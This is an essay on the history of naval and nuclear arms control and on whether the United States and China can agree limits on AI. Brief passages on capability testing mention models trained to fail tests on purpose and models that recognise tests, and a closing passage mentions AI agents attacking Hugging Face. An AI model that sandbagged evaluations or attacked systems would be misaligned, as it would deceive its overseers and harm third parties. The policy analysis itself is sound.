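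The limits also changed how ships were designed. Britain's two permitted new battleships, Nelson and Rodney, had all their main guns in front of the bridge, because grouping them shortened the part of the hull that needed thick armour. Many of the first 10,000-ton cruisers had thin armour because their designers had used up the allowed weight on guns and engines. Japan designed the aircraft carrier Ryujo to stay below 10,000 tons because the treaty didn't count carriers that small. For similar reasons, it crowded weapons onto small torpedo boats, one of which, the Tomozuru, capsized in a storm in 1934.

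The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited battleships, then widely considered the decisive naval weapon, but it did most to advance the aircraft carrier, which later replaced them. It allowed each power to convert two of the capital ships it would otherwise have scrapped into carriers of up to 33,000 tons. The United States turned two unfinished battlecruisers into the Lexington and the Saratoga, and Japan converted the Akagi and the Kaga. Both Japanese ships took part in the attack on Pearl Harbor in 1941.

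### London, and the end of the system

A conference in Geneva in 1927 failed to limit cruisers because the Americans wanted fewer, larger ships for long Pacific voyages, while the British wanted many small ones to guard their trade. The powers reached an agreement in London in 1930. The *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament* (text at NavWeaps) extended the pause in battleship building to the end of 1936, allowed the United States 18 heavy cruisers, Britain 15 and Japan 12, and capped the tonnage of light cruisers, destroyers and submarines.

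The definition of a light cruiser then became the new loophole, because it limited the width of the guns to 6.1 inches but did not limit their number. Japan put fifteen such guns on each ship of its Mogami class and designed the turrets so that it could later install 8-inch guns, which it did in 1939. The United States responded with a light cruiser that also had fifteen guns.

States cheated a good deal on naval tonnage limits. Japan declared the Mogami at 8,500 tons, although it was well over 10,000. Italy's Littorio battleships and Germany's Bismarck exceeded the 35,000-ton limit by at least 5,000 tons. Germany hadn't signed the Washington treaty, but it had accepted the same limit in agreements with Britain. The United States stretched the rules too, claiming an extra 3,000 tons for each of its two converted carriers under a treaty allowance for protecting existing ships against air and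 submarine attack.

All this cheating was in ships' weight, which outsiders can't easily judge by sight, and nobody hid an extra battleship. Naval Gazing (2019) considers it unfair to dismiss the treaties as ineffective, despite the extensive cheating.

The naval treaty system ended because Japan no longer wanted it. Japanese naval officers had resented the unequal ratio from the start, and Japan demanded parity, which Britain and the United States refused. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, which the U.S. State Department's *Statement by the Secretary of State* (1934) called "a source of genuine regret." The limits lapsed on the last day of 1936, and in 1937 Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship of about 64,000 tons.

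Costlow thinks the treaties made the Pacific war more likely. Congress hesitated to pay for ships that the next conference might scrap, so the United States rearmed late. In September 1941 the Japanese government warned in a document that the American navy would overtake Japan's after the following autumn, which gave Japan a motive for preventive war.

But the treaties allowed the United States many more ships than it built. Krepon points out that even in 1936 American plans didn't aim to reach the permitted strength until 1942. Henry Stimson, who had led the American delegation in London, blamed Congress, the president and the public for the shortfall. His explanation is partly self-interested, but the numbers support it.

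### Why they could limit ships but not aircraft

The same powers discussed limits on armies and air forces between the wars and agreed on none. Coe and Vaynman (2019) offer an explanation in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*. Rivals should usually prefer an agreement to an arms race, because they could divide what they are competing for in the same way without paying for the weapons. A state can prove it isn't secretly cheating by letting inspectors in, so fear of cheating can't fully explain why agreements are so rare. But inspectors also learn things that would help their own side in a war, which can make a state unwilling to admit them.

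In one model, one state might arm and another watches it. Suppose the two are dividing something worth 100. Without an agreement, the watching state expects to get 40 and the arming state 50, and the race wastes the other 10. An agreement saves that 10, which the watching state can offer the other state as a reward for complying.

The arming state is tempted to cheat. A secret programme costs it 1 and has a 20 percent chance of producing a new weapon, which would raise its share from 50 to 80. The expected gain is 0.2 × 30 − 1 = 5. But the state loses the reward of 10 if the other side detects the programme or if the finished weapon reveals it. With a chance τ of detection, the expected loss is 10 × (0.2 + 0.8τ). The state gains nothing by cheating if τ is at least 37.5 percent.

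If spies and satellites can detect cheating that reliably, the two states can agree without inspections. Now suppose only inspections can detect cheating. The arming state could throw the inspectors out and start building, which is worth 50 + 5 = 55 to it. The watching state could use what the inspectors have learned to attack or build up its own forces, which is worth 40 plus the value of that knowledge. The agreement has to give each state at least as much as it could get by breaking it, and there is only 100 to divide, so the knowledge can be worth at most 5.

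In this example, a deal requires a detection rate of at least 37.5 percent. If every 10 percentage points of detection give the watching state knowledge worth 1, inspections are safe up to a rate of 50 percent, so a deal is possible. If that knowledge is worth 2, inspections are safe only up to 25 percent, and no deal is possible even though both states would gain from one. Coe and Vaynman call this the trade-off between transparency and security.

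The Washington and London treaties limited battleships without inspections because the British Admiralty was confident that it would hear of any new one. But aircraft factories and trained conscripts could switch quickly from civilian to military use, so only inspectors could have checked limits on them. Britain refused inspections partly because they would have revealed how few supplies it had. A minister called this the "bareness of the cupboard", and the government feared that France would stop trusting British promises of protection if it saw the shortage.

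Saddam Hussein's Iraq faced the same problem after 1991. It had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996, but the office that hid them also guarded Saddam, and American agents had used earlier inspections to contact people plotting against him. He obstructed the inspectors to stay alive, and Washington took this as evidence that he had weapons.

The theory explains well which weapons the powers could limit in 1922. It explains less well why the treaties collapsed, because Japan left even though everyone could see that it was complying with the limit on battleships. Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit than warships, since they are neither large nor easy to tell from civilian products.

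### Several warheads on one missile

The clearest case of competition getting around a limit is the multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicle, or MIRV. A ballistic missile's engines burn for only a few minutes, after which its warhead coasts through space and falls on its target. A missile with MIRVs carries several warheads on a small final stage called a bus. Before releasing each warhead, the bus adjusts its course by briefly firing its thrusters, so that each one falls on a different target. Over 10,000 kilometres, a sideways push of 50 metres per second moves the point of impact by roughly 50 kilometres.

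The United States had several reasons to build MIRVs. The Soviets were installing missile defences around Moscow, and many warheads would overwhelm them more easily than a few. The Pentagon had also capped its force at 1,000 Minuteman missiles, and MIRVs were a cheap way to cover more targets without building more missiles. The Air Force and Navy both wanted them.

American engineers first tested MIRVs in August 1968, more than a year before the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) with the Soviet Union began. In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge both countries to suspend testing and deployment. That month American negotiators proposed a ban, but it depended on inspections inside the Soviet Union, which Moscow had always refused. The Soviets proposed to ban production and deployment but not tests. Their proposal would have let them catch up in testing, and the Americans couldn't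 have checked what Soviet factories were making.

The United States and the Soviet Union each proposed a ban on MIRVs that suited its own position. MIRVs let one missile carry several warheads, each aimed at a different target. The Americans had already done most of their testing, so a ban on tests would have preserved their lead, and they didn't want to give up a weapon that worked. The first MIRVs entered service in June 1970.

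Timing mattered because the missiles were easiest to observe during tests. A test missile flies thousands of kilometres in the open, and radar can track it as it releases its warheads. Once a missile is in a silo, satellite images can't show whether it carries one warhead or three. A ban would therefore have had to come before the tests were finished.

### SALT I counted launchers

The superpowers signed their first agreement in May 1972. For five years, neither would build new fixed launchers for land-based intercontinental missiles, of which the United States had 1,054 and the Soviet Union about 1,618. The agreement also capped submarine launchers. An American proposal for a similar freeze had failed in 1964. Coe and Vaynman explain that the 1972 agreement worked because satellites could by then photograph silos and submarines reliably, so neither side needed inspectors. Each side also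 promised not to interfere with the other's satellites.

The agreement set no limit on warheads. The United States put three on each of 550 Minuteman III missiles and about ten on each of 496 Poseidon submarine missiles. Each of these 1,046 launchers could previously hit only one target, but together they now held about 6,600 independently aimed warheads. By common estimates, the United States went from about 4,000 long-range warheads in 1970 to about 10,000 in 1980.

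The American lead lasted about five years. The Soviets tested MIRVs in 1973 and soon deployed them on much larger missiles, which could carry more warheads. They eventually had 308 SS-18s, their heaviest missile, with up to ten warheads each, enough to aim three at every Minuteman silo. Henry Kissinger, who had directed the American side of the talks, said in 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world".

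Besides increasing the number of warheads, MIRVs on land-based missiles reward whoever fires first. Suppose one warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying a silo. If every missile carries one warhead, an attacker uses up a missile to destroy 0.8 enemy missiles on average, so a first strike leaves it worse off. If each missile carries ten warheads and the attacker aims two at every silo, one missile destroys 4.8 on average. Missiles that carry many warheads also become the most tempting targets.

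An agreement meant to stabilise the rivalry left out the development that did most to destabilise it. If Green is right that American leaders at the time used arms control to compete, they weren't entirely naive about the omission.

### The treaty that limited testing

In 1972, the United States and the Soviet Union signed the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty. It allowed each side only two sites, with 100 interceptors at each, and they cut this to one site in 1974. More unusually, it restricted weapons that nobody had built yet. Neither side could develop, test or deploy missile defences based at sea, in the air, in space or on mobile launchers on land. Nor could they test other weapons, such as anti-aircraft missiles, against long-range missiles.

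The treaty allowed laboratory research. American officials told the Senate that the ban on development began when a weapon reached field tests, because that was the first stage the other side could see. The treaty also restricted large radars, which take years to build and are easy to photograph from satellites. A secret national missile defence would have needed such radars long before it was ready.

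Neither side gave up much in the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. The Soviets had one limited system around Moscow, and the Americans had an unfinished one that the Senate had barely approved. Defences also looked like a bad investment, because adding warheads cost less than adding interceptors to stop them. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) finds that the Nixon administration pursued disarmament, stability and advantage at the same time in negotiating the treaty. Officials who disagreed about the purpose of arms control could still support the treaty.

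The ABM Treaty removed the main public argument for MIRVs, since there would be no large Soviet defence to overwhelm, but the United States kept deploying them. By then the missiles were in production and the military had found other uses for them.

The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty lasted thirty years, although the Soviet Union violated it by building a large radar near Krasnoyarsk, where the treaty did not allow one. The Soviet government admitted the violation in 1989. In 1985 the Reagan administration tried to reinterpret the treaty to allow tests of new kinds of missile defence in space, but Congress resisted. President George W. Bush withdrew from the treaty in 2002 because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea.

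The ABM Treaty is the best evidence that states can limit an improving technology before they deploy it widely. But conditions were favourable, because the banned technology worked badly, its tests were visible, and each side felt fairly safe without it. MIRVs, by contrast, worked well, and the country that had them saw no reason to stop.

### Repairing the omission

Later treaties tried to bring warheads under control.

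| Agreement | Main limits | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| SALT II (1979) | 2,400 missile launchers and bombers, falling to 2,250; at most 1,200 missiles with MIRVs | Never ratified; both sides largely kept to it until 1986 |
| START I (1991) | 1,600 missiles and bombers; 6,000 warheads by the treaty's counting rules | In force from 1994 to 2009 |
| START II (1993) | 3,000 to 3,500 warheads; no MIRVs on land-based missiles | Never took effect |
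| New START (2010) | 1,550 deployed warheads; 700 deployed missiles and bombers | In force from 2011 to February 2026 |

To deal with the hidden warheads, SALT II counted every missile of a given type as having MIRVs if that type had ever been tested with them. The treaty also capped the number of warheads on new missiles. But the limits were high, since the 820 land-based missiles with MIRVs that it allowed could carry 8,200 warheads at ten each. After the Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan, President Carter asked the Senate to postpone its vote on the treaty.

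Further progress required inspectors, because satellites could miss mobile missile launchers. The superpowers first accepted inspectors on a large scale in the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987, which banned a class of land-based missiles that used such launchers. The Americans had first demanded inspections anywhere at any time, but then realised that they couldn't accept Soviet inspectors on those terms.

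The solution was to limit what inspectors could see. The Soviets made the banned SS-20 in the same factory as the permitted SS-25, and the two missiles looked much alike from outside. At the factory gate, American inspectors used an X-ray device to measure one part of each departing missile, which was enough to identify an SS-20 without revealing how the SS-25 worked. Coe and Vaynman treat this as their best example of easing the trade-off between verification and secrecy. Soviet politics also changed, as the country's leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, and his colleagues concluded that the army was mostly hiding its own disorganisation.

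START I used many kinds of inspection and cut both arsenals deeply. It took effect only after the Soviet Union had collapsed, so it is hard to say how much of the reduction was due to the treaty.

START II was the most direct attempt to reverse the mistake of 1970, when the first MIRVs were deployed. It would have removed the dangerous MIRVs, those on land-based missiles, but it failed because of a dispute over missile defenses. The Russian parliament delayed its approval until 2000 and tied it to the survival of the ABM Treaty, which limited those defenses. When the United States left that treaty in June 2002, Russia declared the next day that START II no longer bound it.

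### After New START

New START counted the warheads actually on each missile, and inspectors could check the count by looking under a selected nose cone. Russia suspended its participation in 2023. According to an American compliance report quoted in the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit during parts of 2024. The treaty's expiry on 5 February 2026 ended more than 50 years of limits on the two largest nuclear arsenals, according to Africanews' *US, Russia seek new arms talks as last nuclear pact expires* (2026).

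Russia had offered to keep to New START's main limits for another year, without verification. The United States wanted a new agreement that included China. Russia's foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, then said that Moscow would respect the limits for as long as Washington did (PBS's *Russia says it will stick to New START's nuclear arms limits*). Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) reported that by August the two governments weren't talking about it.

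MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads, make this informal restraint fragile. An American submarine missile can carry up to eight warheads and usually carries fewer, so the United States could add hundreds without building new missiles. Russia's larger missiles have similar spare room. Satellite images would still show the same number of launchers, and neither side would know how many warheads the other's missiles carried. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits* says both countries seem poised to deploy more weapons.

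On 19 November 2026 the presidents of the United States, Russia and China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their joint statement contained no steps towards limits (Arms Control Association, *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction*, 2026). It also had no timetable, and President Putin said it set no ambitious goals and wouldn't force countries to comply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit*, 2026).

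China's position is the main obstacle to a new treaty. Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that Washington and Moscow used arms control during the Cold War partly to protect their joint dominance, an aim that China has no reason to share. According to AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026), China has more than 600 warheads, while the United States and Russia are each thought to have more than 5,000. President Trump said that when he asks China to stop building, it asks whether he would give up 2,000 American warheads. Japan accepted a limit of 60 percent of American naval tonnage in 1922 because its admirals expected to lose an unrestricted naval race. A treaty that froze today's numbers would limit China to about 12 percent of the American arsenal while its own is growing quickly.

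## Can limits on AI be agreed when no threshold marks where to stop?

The United States and China could agree to limit AI without a natural threshold, but they would have to choose a limit, keep revising it as the technology improved, and accept its effect on the gap between them. In 2026 they agreed to hold talks and to set up a channel for AI incidents, but they published no limit on AI itself.

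Past treaties worked best when they limited things outsiders could count, such as battleships and missile silos. When AI improves in small steps, no single model is an obvious place to stop, so negotiators have the same trouble choosing a limit that a government has deciding when to attack.

### Who gains from the line

Each side would like the line drawn just behind its own position, so that it keeps what it has and its rival stops short. The United States proposed such a line in 1970, when it offered to ban tests of multiple-warhead missiles after doing most of its own. In AI, a line just behind the American position would lock in the American lead, while one just behind China's would force American companies to give up their best models.

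Suppose the two countries set a maximum of 1,400 on the American testing centre's scale, where GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, and both sides gain 58 points a month. American companies would reach the maximum in about two and a half months and then have to wait. Chinese companies would reach it about eight months later, ending the American lead. Any fixed maximum would end the lead if it lasted long enough, whereas a limit on the rate of improvement that applied equally to both countries would preserve it. The leader should therefore prefer to limit the rate and the follower to limit the level, even if they agree completely about the danger.

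### Candidate lines

The easiest threshold to write down is the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act of 2024 presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. President Biden's 2023 executive order, which Trump revoked, required companies to report models trained with more than 10^26. Outsiders can use a data centre's electricity use to estimate the most computation it could have done, and the chips could provide better records.

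A compute limit goes out of date quickly. Epoch estimates that training Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 operations, which is below both figures, although the model was only months behind the best American ones. If software efficiency doubles every six months, regulators who want to hold capability constant must halve the limit just as often. The table starts from a limit of 10^26 operations. Its last column gives the time that 750 H100 chips would take to reach the limit at 40 percent of their top speed. A foreign data centre can offer Chinese companies roughly that many chips without an American licence.

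| Years from the start | Limit (operations) | Time needed by 750 chips |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10^26 | 10.6 years |
| 1 | 2.5 × 10^25 | 2.6 years |
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 8 months |
| 3 | 1.6 × 10^24 | 2 months |
| 4 | 3.9 × 10^23 | 2 weeks |

A rule that begins by restricting a few giant companies would soon have to cover clusters that a university could afford. Developers can evade it by distilling a stronger model, splitting training into several runs, or using more computation when the model answers questions.

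The limit would go out of date more slowly if states also restricted the research that makes training more efficient. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, propose a draft agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would restrict both the scale of training and dangerous AI research, while people kept using today's safe applications. But research is much harder to police than data centres, because a researcher can have a good idea anywhere.

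A limit on tested capabilities is closer to the danger itself. States could agree, for example, that nobody may release a model that can break into a well-defended network unaided. Testers would run each model on tasks its developer had never seen, and write new ones when models solved the old ones. A developer could cheat by training its model to fail on purpose, and some models already recognise tests. The testers might also fail to find the upper limit of a model's abilities, as METR did with Mythos 5. Joint American and Chinese testing would also show each side which kinds of attack the other knows how to look for.

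Limits on particular uses of AI don't go out of date in the same way. In November 2024 Biden and Xi Jinping affirmed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, and that rule means the same thing however good the models get. But neither side can inspect the other's command system to check that it is complying. A state could also obey the rule while letting AI interpret the warning data and recommend a launch, with an officer approving it in a few minutes. In 1979 Brzezinski learned that a warning of a Soviet missile attack was false because other warning systems showed nothing. If one AI system had interpreted all the sensor data, he would have had much less independent evidence. Still, no government wants a machine to start a nuclear war by mistake, so this rule needs less policing than most.

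The last candidate is automated AI research, where AI systems could improve their successors faster than people can check them. States could agree that software efficiency may double no more than once every three months, for example, and they wouldn't need to update that limit each time models improved. But only the companies know their doubling times, and a company could claim that people are in charge merely because somebody approves each experiment.

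Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* summarises a proposal from the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, to slow research without stopping it. Governments would specify the point at which automated research is likely to pose severe risks, then give any company that passed it incentives to move resources from the riskiest research into making automation safer or spreading the benefits of existing AI. IFP admits that nobody understands well how much automation will speed up progress or how dangerous that will be, so the first threshold would be partly a guess.

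### The dead zone

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, expect efforts to control AI itself to fail wherever the limit is set. They put AI in a "dead zone" for arms control for two reasons. Civilian and military AI look alike, so a state can pass one off as the other. AI is also so widespread in armies and economies that inspectors who could tell the two apart would learn secrets no state would give up. This is an extreme form of the trade-off between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman described.

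Arms control is manageable when a technology is widespread or when its military and civilian uses are hard to tell apart, but AI has both properties. Ships and aircraft are everywhere, yet outsiders can usually tell a warship from a freighter. Nuclear technology serves both power stations and bombs, but it is used in few areas, so inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) learn little about a country's other forces when they visit a reactor. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the popular idea of an IAEA for AI. To check a model properly, inspectors would probably need to see its algorithms, training data and uses.

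They would rather stop AI from pushing other weapons into the dead zone. AI is an enabling technology, like the internal combustion engine and digital computing. The engine made military vehicles easier to tell from civilian ones, while computing made many military and civilian systems harder to tell apart. They think AI will mostly make them harder to tell apart. A warship without a crew doesn't need cabins, so it can look like a cargo ship. Software could convert crop-monitoring drones into scouts or bombers in hours, not months.

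Governments' choices can make weapons easier to tell apart from similar technology. In the 1960s the superpowers deployed long-range missiles and space rockets in much the same way. By the 1970s they had put the missiles in hardened silos to survive an attack and kept the large liquid-fuelled space rockets above ground. They had other reasons for this, but it let outsiders tell the two apart.

Vaynman and Volpe suggest doing something similar with AI on purpose. Military systems could carry a cryptographic watermark, run on separate chips and isolated networks, and record their reasoning in a form people can check. They doubt that one dominant state could impose such rules, because Chinese companies kept building competitive models despite American export controls, or that two states could, because other countries and private companies matter too. They propose an "AI cartel" of leading states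 and companies that would follow common standards and impose stricter conditions on outsiders. Members would make those standards a condition for sharing military AI or giving security guarantees.

The leading states would gain because weapons deter only rivals that know about them, and because these states could still negotiate limits on visible weapons later. Vaynman and Volpe think companies would join for commercial reasons, as they have before. Wood certified by the Forest Stewardship Council sells at higher prices. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. In the Kimberley Process, which certifies diamonds, governments in 86 countries provide customs checks that no company could run alone. Governments also buy a lot of AI and can set standards for what they buy.

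Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that the cartel would work only if secret leads were short and cheating brought only a limited advantage. Being first to AGI must also not let one state eliminate its adversaries, and the rules must not weaken members elsewhere by exposing company secrets. They assume most of these conditions hold, and cite China's rapid progress as evidence. But the argument for balance rests on nearly the same assumptions, so the cartel would work best where rivals already had the least to fear.

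A more practical weakness of the watermark is that a cheating state would leave it off, so a missing mark doesn't prove that a system is civilian. Finding unmarked military systems would take the kind of inspection that Vaynman and Volpe say states won't accept. Armed forces also want the best commercial models. Anthropic announced in 2024 that it had put Claude in a top-secret environment to help the American nuclear weapons agency evaluate risks. The agency can run such a model on separate hardware fairly easily, but it would lose a lot if it had to use a different model.

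### Checking the chips

In the same collection, Miles Brundage calls for baseline standards, backed by verification and incentives to comply. Verification could avoid the dead zone if a device proved one fact about a computation and kept everything else secret. American inspectors at a Soviet missile factory did something like this when they measured a single part of each departing missile.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, describe how AI chips might be used to verify compliance with limits on AI. Each chip would carry a small extra processor, in a tamper-resistant enclosure, that would produce verifiable claims about what the chip had done or would do. It might certify, for instance, that a training run had stayed below an agreed size, without revealing the data or the method.

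Both countries would have to trust the device. Existing security chips were designed for commercial use and are often not secure enough, and a state might suspect that they contain a hidden weakness. Some people think the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. Aarne and Petrie suggest that the two countries design a new device together and justify every choice to each other. If they can't cooperate that closely, they could put two processors on each chip, one made by each side, and lock the chip if the outputs don't match. Aarne and Petrie guess that the second processor might raise the added cost from 5 percent of the chip's price to 10 percent.

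Inspectors would also watch the factories and examine a random sample of finished devices, perhaps one in a thousand. If a cheat slipped 1,000 doctored chips into production, they would have a 63 percent chance of picking at least one. With 3,000 chips, the chance would be 95 percent. Secretly training a leading model would probably take many more than 3,000. But a thief who wants to copy a powerful model may need only one doctored chip, and the sample would miss it 999 times in 1,000. Aarne and Petrie therefore add tamper-evident shipping, random allocation of chips to customers, a registry of factories and data centres, and intelligence agencies that look for cheats.

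Their system could also help with limits that go out of date. They expect any definition of an AI-relevant chip to be imperfect, and want states to monitor and renegotiate it. The rules on the chips could be updated too, with each update expiring after a limited time and the chips returning to a baseline. The states could then lower a limit on training every six months without building new hardware. They would still have to agree on who approves the updates, since a state with a veto could use it against its rival's chips. The chips also cannot detect what an army will do with a finished model.

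### Plan A

*AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in 2026, is meant to avoid choosing a threshold in advance. In it, a deal between the United States and China delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, explained the scenario on a Lawfare podcast.

Under the deal, all new AI research and training would happen in open data centres. Monitors from the United States, China and perhaps countries such as Singapore and Switzerland would make sure that the operators logged and published everything. Ordinary users' conversations would stay private because they would run in separate centres, where slow connections between the chips would make training extremely inefficient. Scientists everywhere could then debate the safety of a new kind of training while it was happening. Publication would also help companies in other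 countries catch up, which Kokotajlo wants because he fears a monopoly almost as much as a loss of control.

The plan starts with finding the chips. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* reports the group's estimate that the two countries could trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, because most are in very large data centres and the rest appear in sales records. The monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare.

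The missing 1.5 percent of the world's chips might matter. Kokotajlo guesses that ten times as much compute makes research about three times as fast. By that rule, a secret project with all the missing chips would do research about a seventh as fast as a project with the world's whole stock. It could still get ahead if the agreement slowed open research by more than that, and it could start from everything the open centres had published.

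If the deal collapsed after several years, the race that followed would also be more dangerous than today's, because there would be far more chips to race with. With a hundred times the compute, research would go about ten times as fast. The plan therefore has the parties build new data centres that they can destroy if the deal breaks down, which would return everyone to roughly the compute they had at the start. Kokotajlo calls this a fail-safe and says the plan could do without it, but at greater risk. The parties would have agreed to this destruction, unlike the sabotage that Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang proposed.

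Kokotajlo now regrets that almost nothing important happens in the scenario until China signs. He thinks strict American rules would make China more likely to sign. He was encouraged that about 1,000 employees of AI companies had signed a petition asking for governments to be able to slow AI development and coordinate this internationally, and that OpenAI and Anthropic had broadly endorsed the petition.

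The political objection is more serious than the technical ones. Friedman argues in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* that checking compliance doesn't settle who keeps the lead, who sets the thresholds or who inspects sites linked to the military. The plan Friedman criticizes attracts China by giving it access to algorithms and time to catch up, the concessions Washington is least likely to make. A deal that preserved a decisive American advantage would look to Beijing like containment. Better chips don't resolve this dispute over whether to limit the level of AI capability or the rate of progress. Publishing all training would also mean publishing military training, and it is hard to imagine either army agreeing to that.

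### What Washington and Beijing agreed in 2026

Trump and Xi discussed AI at their summit in Beijing in May and agreed to start talks between their governments, according to the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026). They signed nothing on AI (Stan, *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two*, 2026). The new Board of Trade seemed meant for non-sensitive goods, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that it left AI and advanced chips "outside the room".

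The September summit in Washington produced a little more. *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026), the official list published by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua, includes two items on AI: an AI Dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", with the next exchange in November, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two countries' armed forces would also conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

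The White House gave a similar account but added that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). The Chinese list calls it AI throughout. Berkowitz also noted that nobody had explained which incidents were serious enough for the channel, or what each side would have to tell the other. Analysts quoted in CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) found no major breakthrough but thought the working groups could help keep disputes from escalating.

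The presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. News reports afterwards described joint guardrails for AI, which BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) called "minimum guardrails". It also reported that the two had discussed superintelligence without defining it specifically. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) doesn't mention an agreement on guardrails or the dialogue that was due that month. It attributes only to Xi the view that the countries should communicate more about AI's safety risks and ensure that AI "always remains under human control". On the same day, Trump rejected global regulation of AI, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

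The most specific claim came from Treasury Secretary Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that both presidents wanted humans involved in any military decision made with AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him as saying "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". That wording could exclude smaller operations, such as a strike by a few drones, and it doesn't define involvement. The Chinese account of the meeting doesn't include Bessent's claim. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) points out that neither side has explained how the rule would work.

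Bessent insisted that the understanding had nothing to do with competition between the two countries, and in the same interview said that American laboratories needed to keep their lead. His government had tightened controls on chips three days before the summit. The presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

### Small steps

Gradual progress should make agreements easier in one respect, because the parties can start with small promises and stop if the other side breaks them. Suppose two countries pause development for six months and one secretly carries on. If capability doubles every year, the cheat becomes 1.41 times as capable as it would have been. If they instead pause for one month at a time and renew only after checking, the cheat becomes only 1.06 times as capable before the other side can respond. That loss is small enough for countries to risk with a rival they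 don't trust, and without a known last round, neither has an obvious moment to defect.

The advantage gained by cheating depends on how fast AI improves. If capability doubles every two months, one month of cheating multiplies it by 1.41, as much as six months would if capability doubled every year. Renewing an agreement every month offers little protection if it takes four months to discover that a laboratory kept training.

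Small breaches are also easier to get away with. A government is unlikely to abandon a treaty because its rival trained a model 5 percent above the limit, just as nobody left the naval treaties over cruisers that were a few thousand tons too heavy. And some steps can't be reversed. A country can restart a paused training run, but it can't recall an open-weight model that people have downloaded or make a rival forget a published method.

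Beijing and Washington could begin with steps that don't require either to give up capability. IFP recommends that the US government use the new dialogue to write joint guidelines on rapid growth in AI capability and to prepare ways to check them. Even agreeing on terms takes time. Tsinghua CISS, a research centre in Beijing, has held 14 rounds of unofficial talks on AI and security with Brookings since 2019, and the work has included three reports on terminology.

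The incident channel needs definitions most urgently. If the OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face in July had broken into a Chinese company instead, Beijing might well have suspected the American government. A duty to report such cases quickly would not set either country back in the race, although the companies would first have to tell their own governments.
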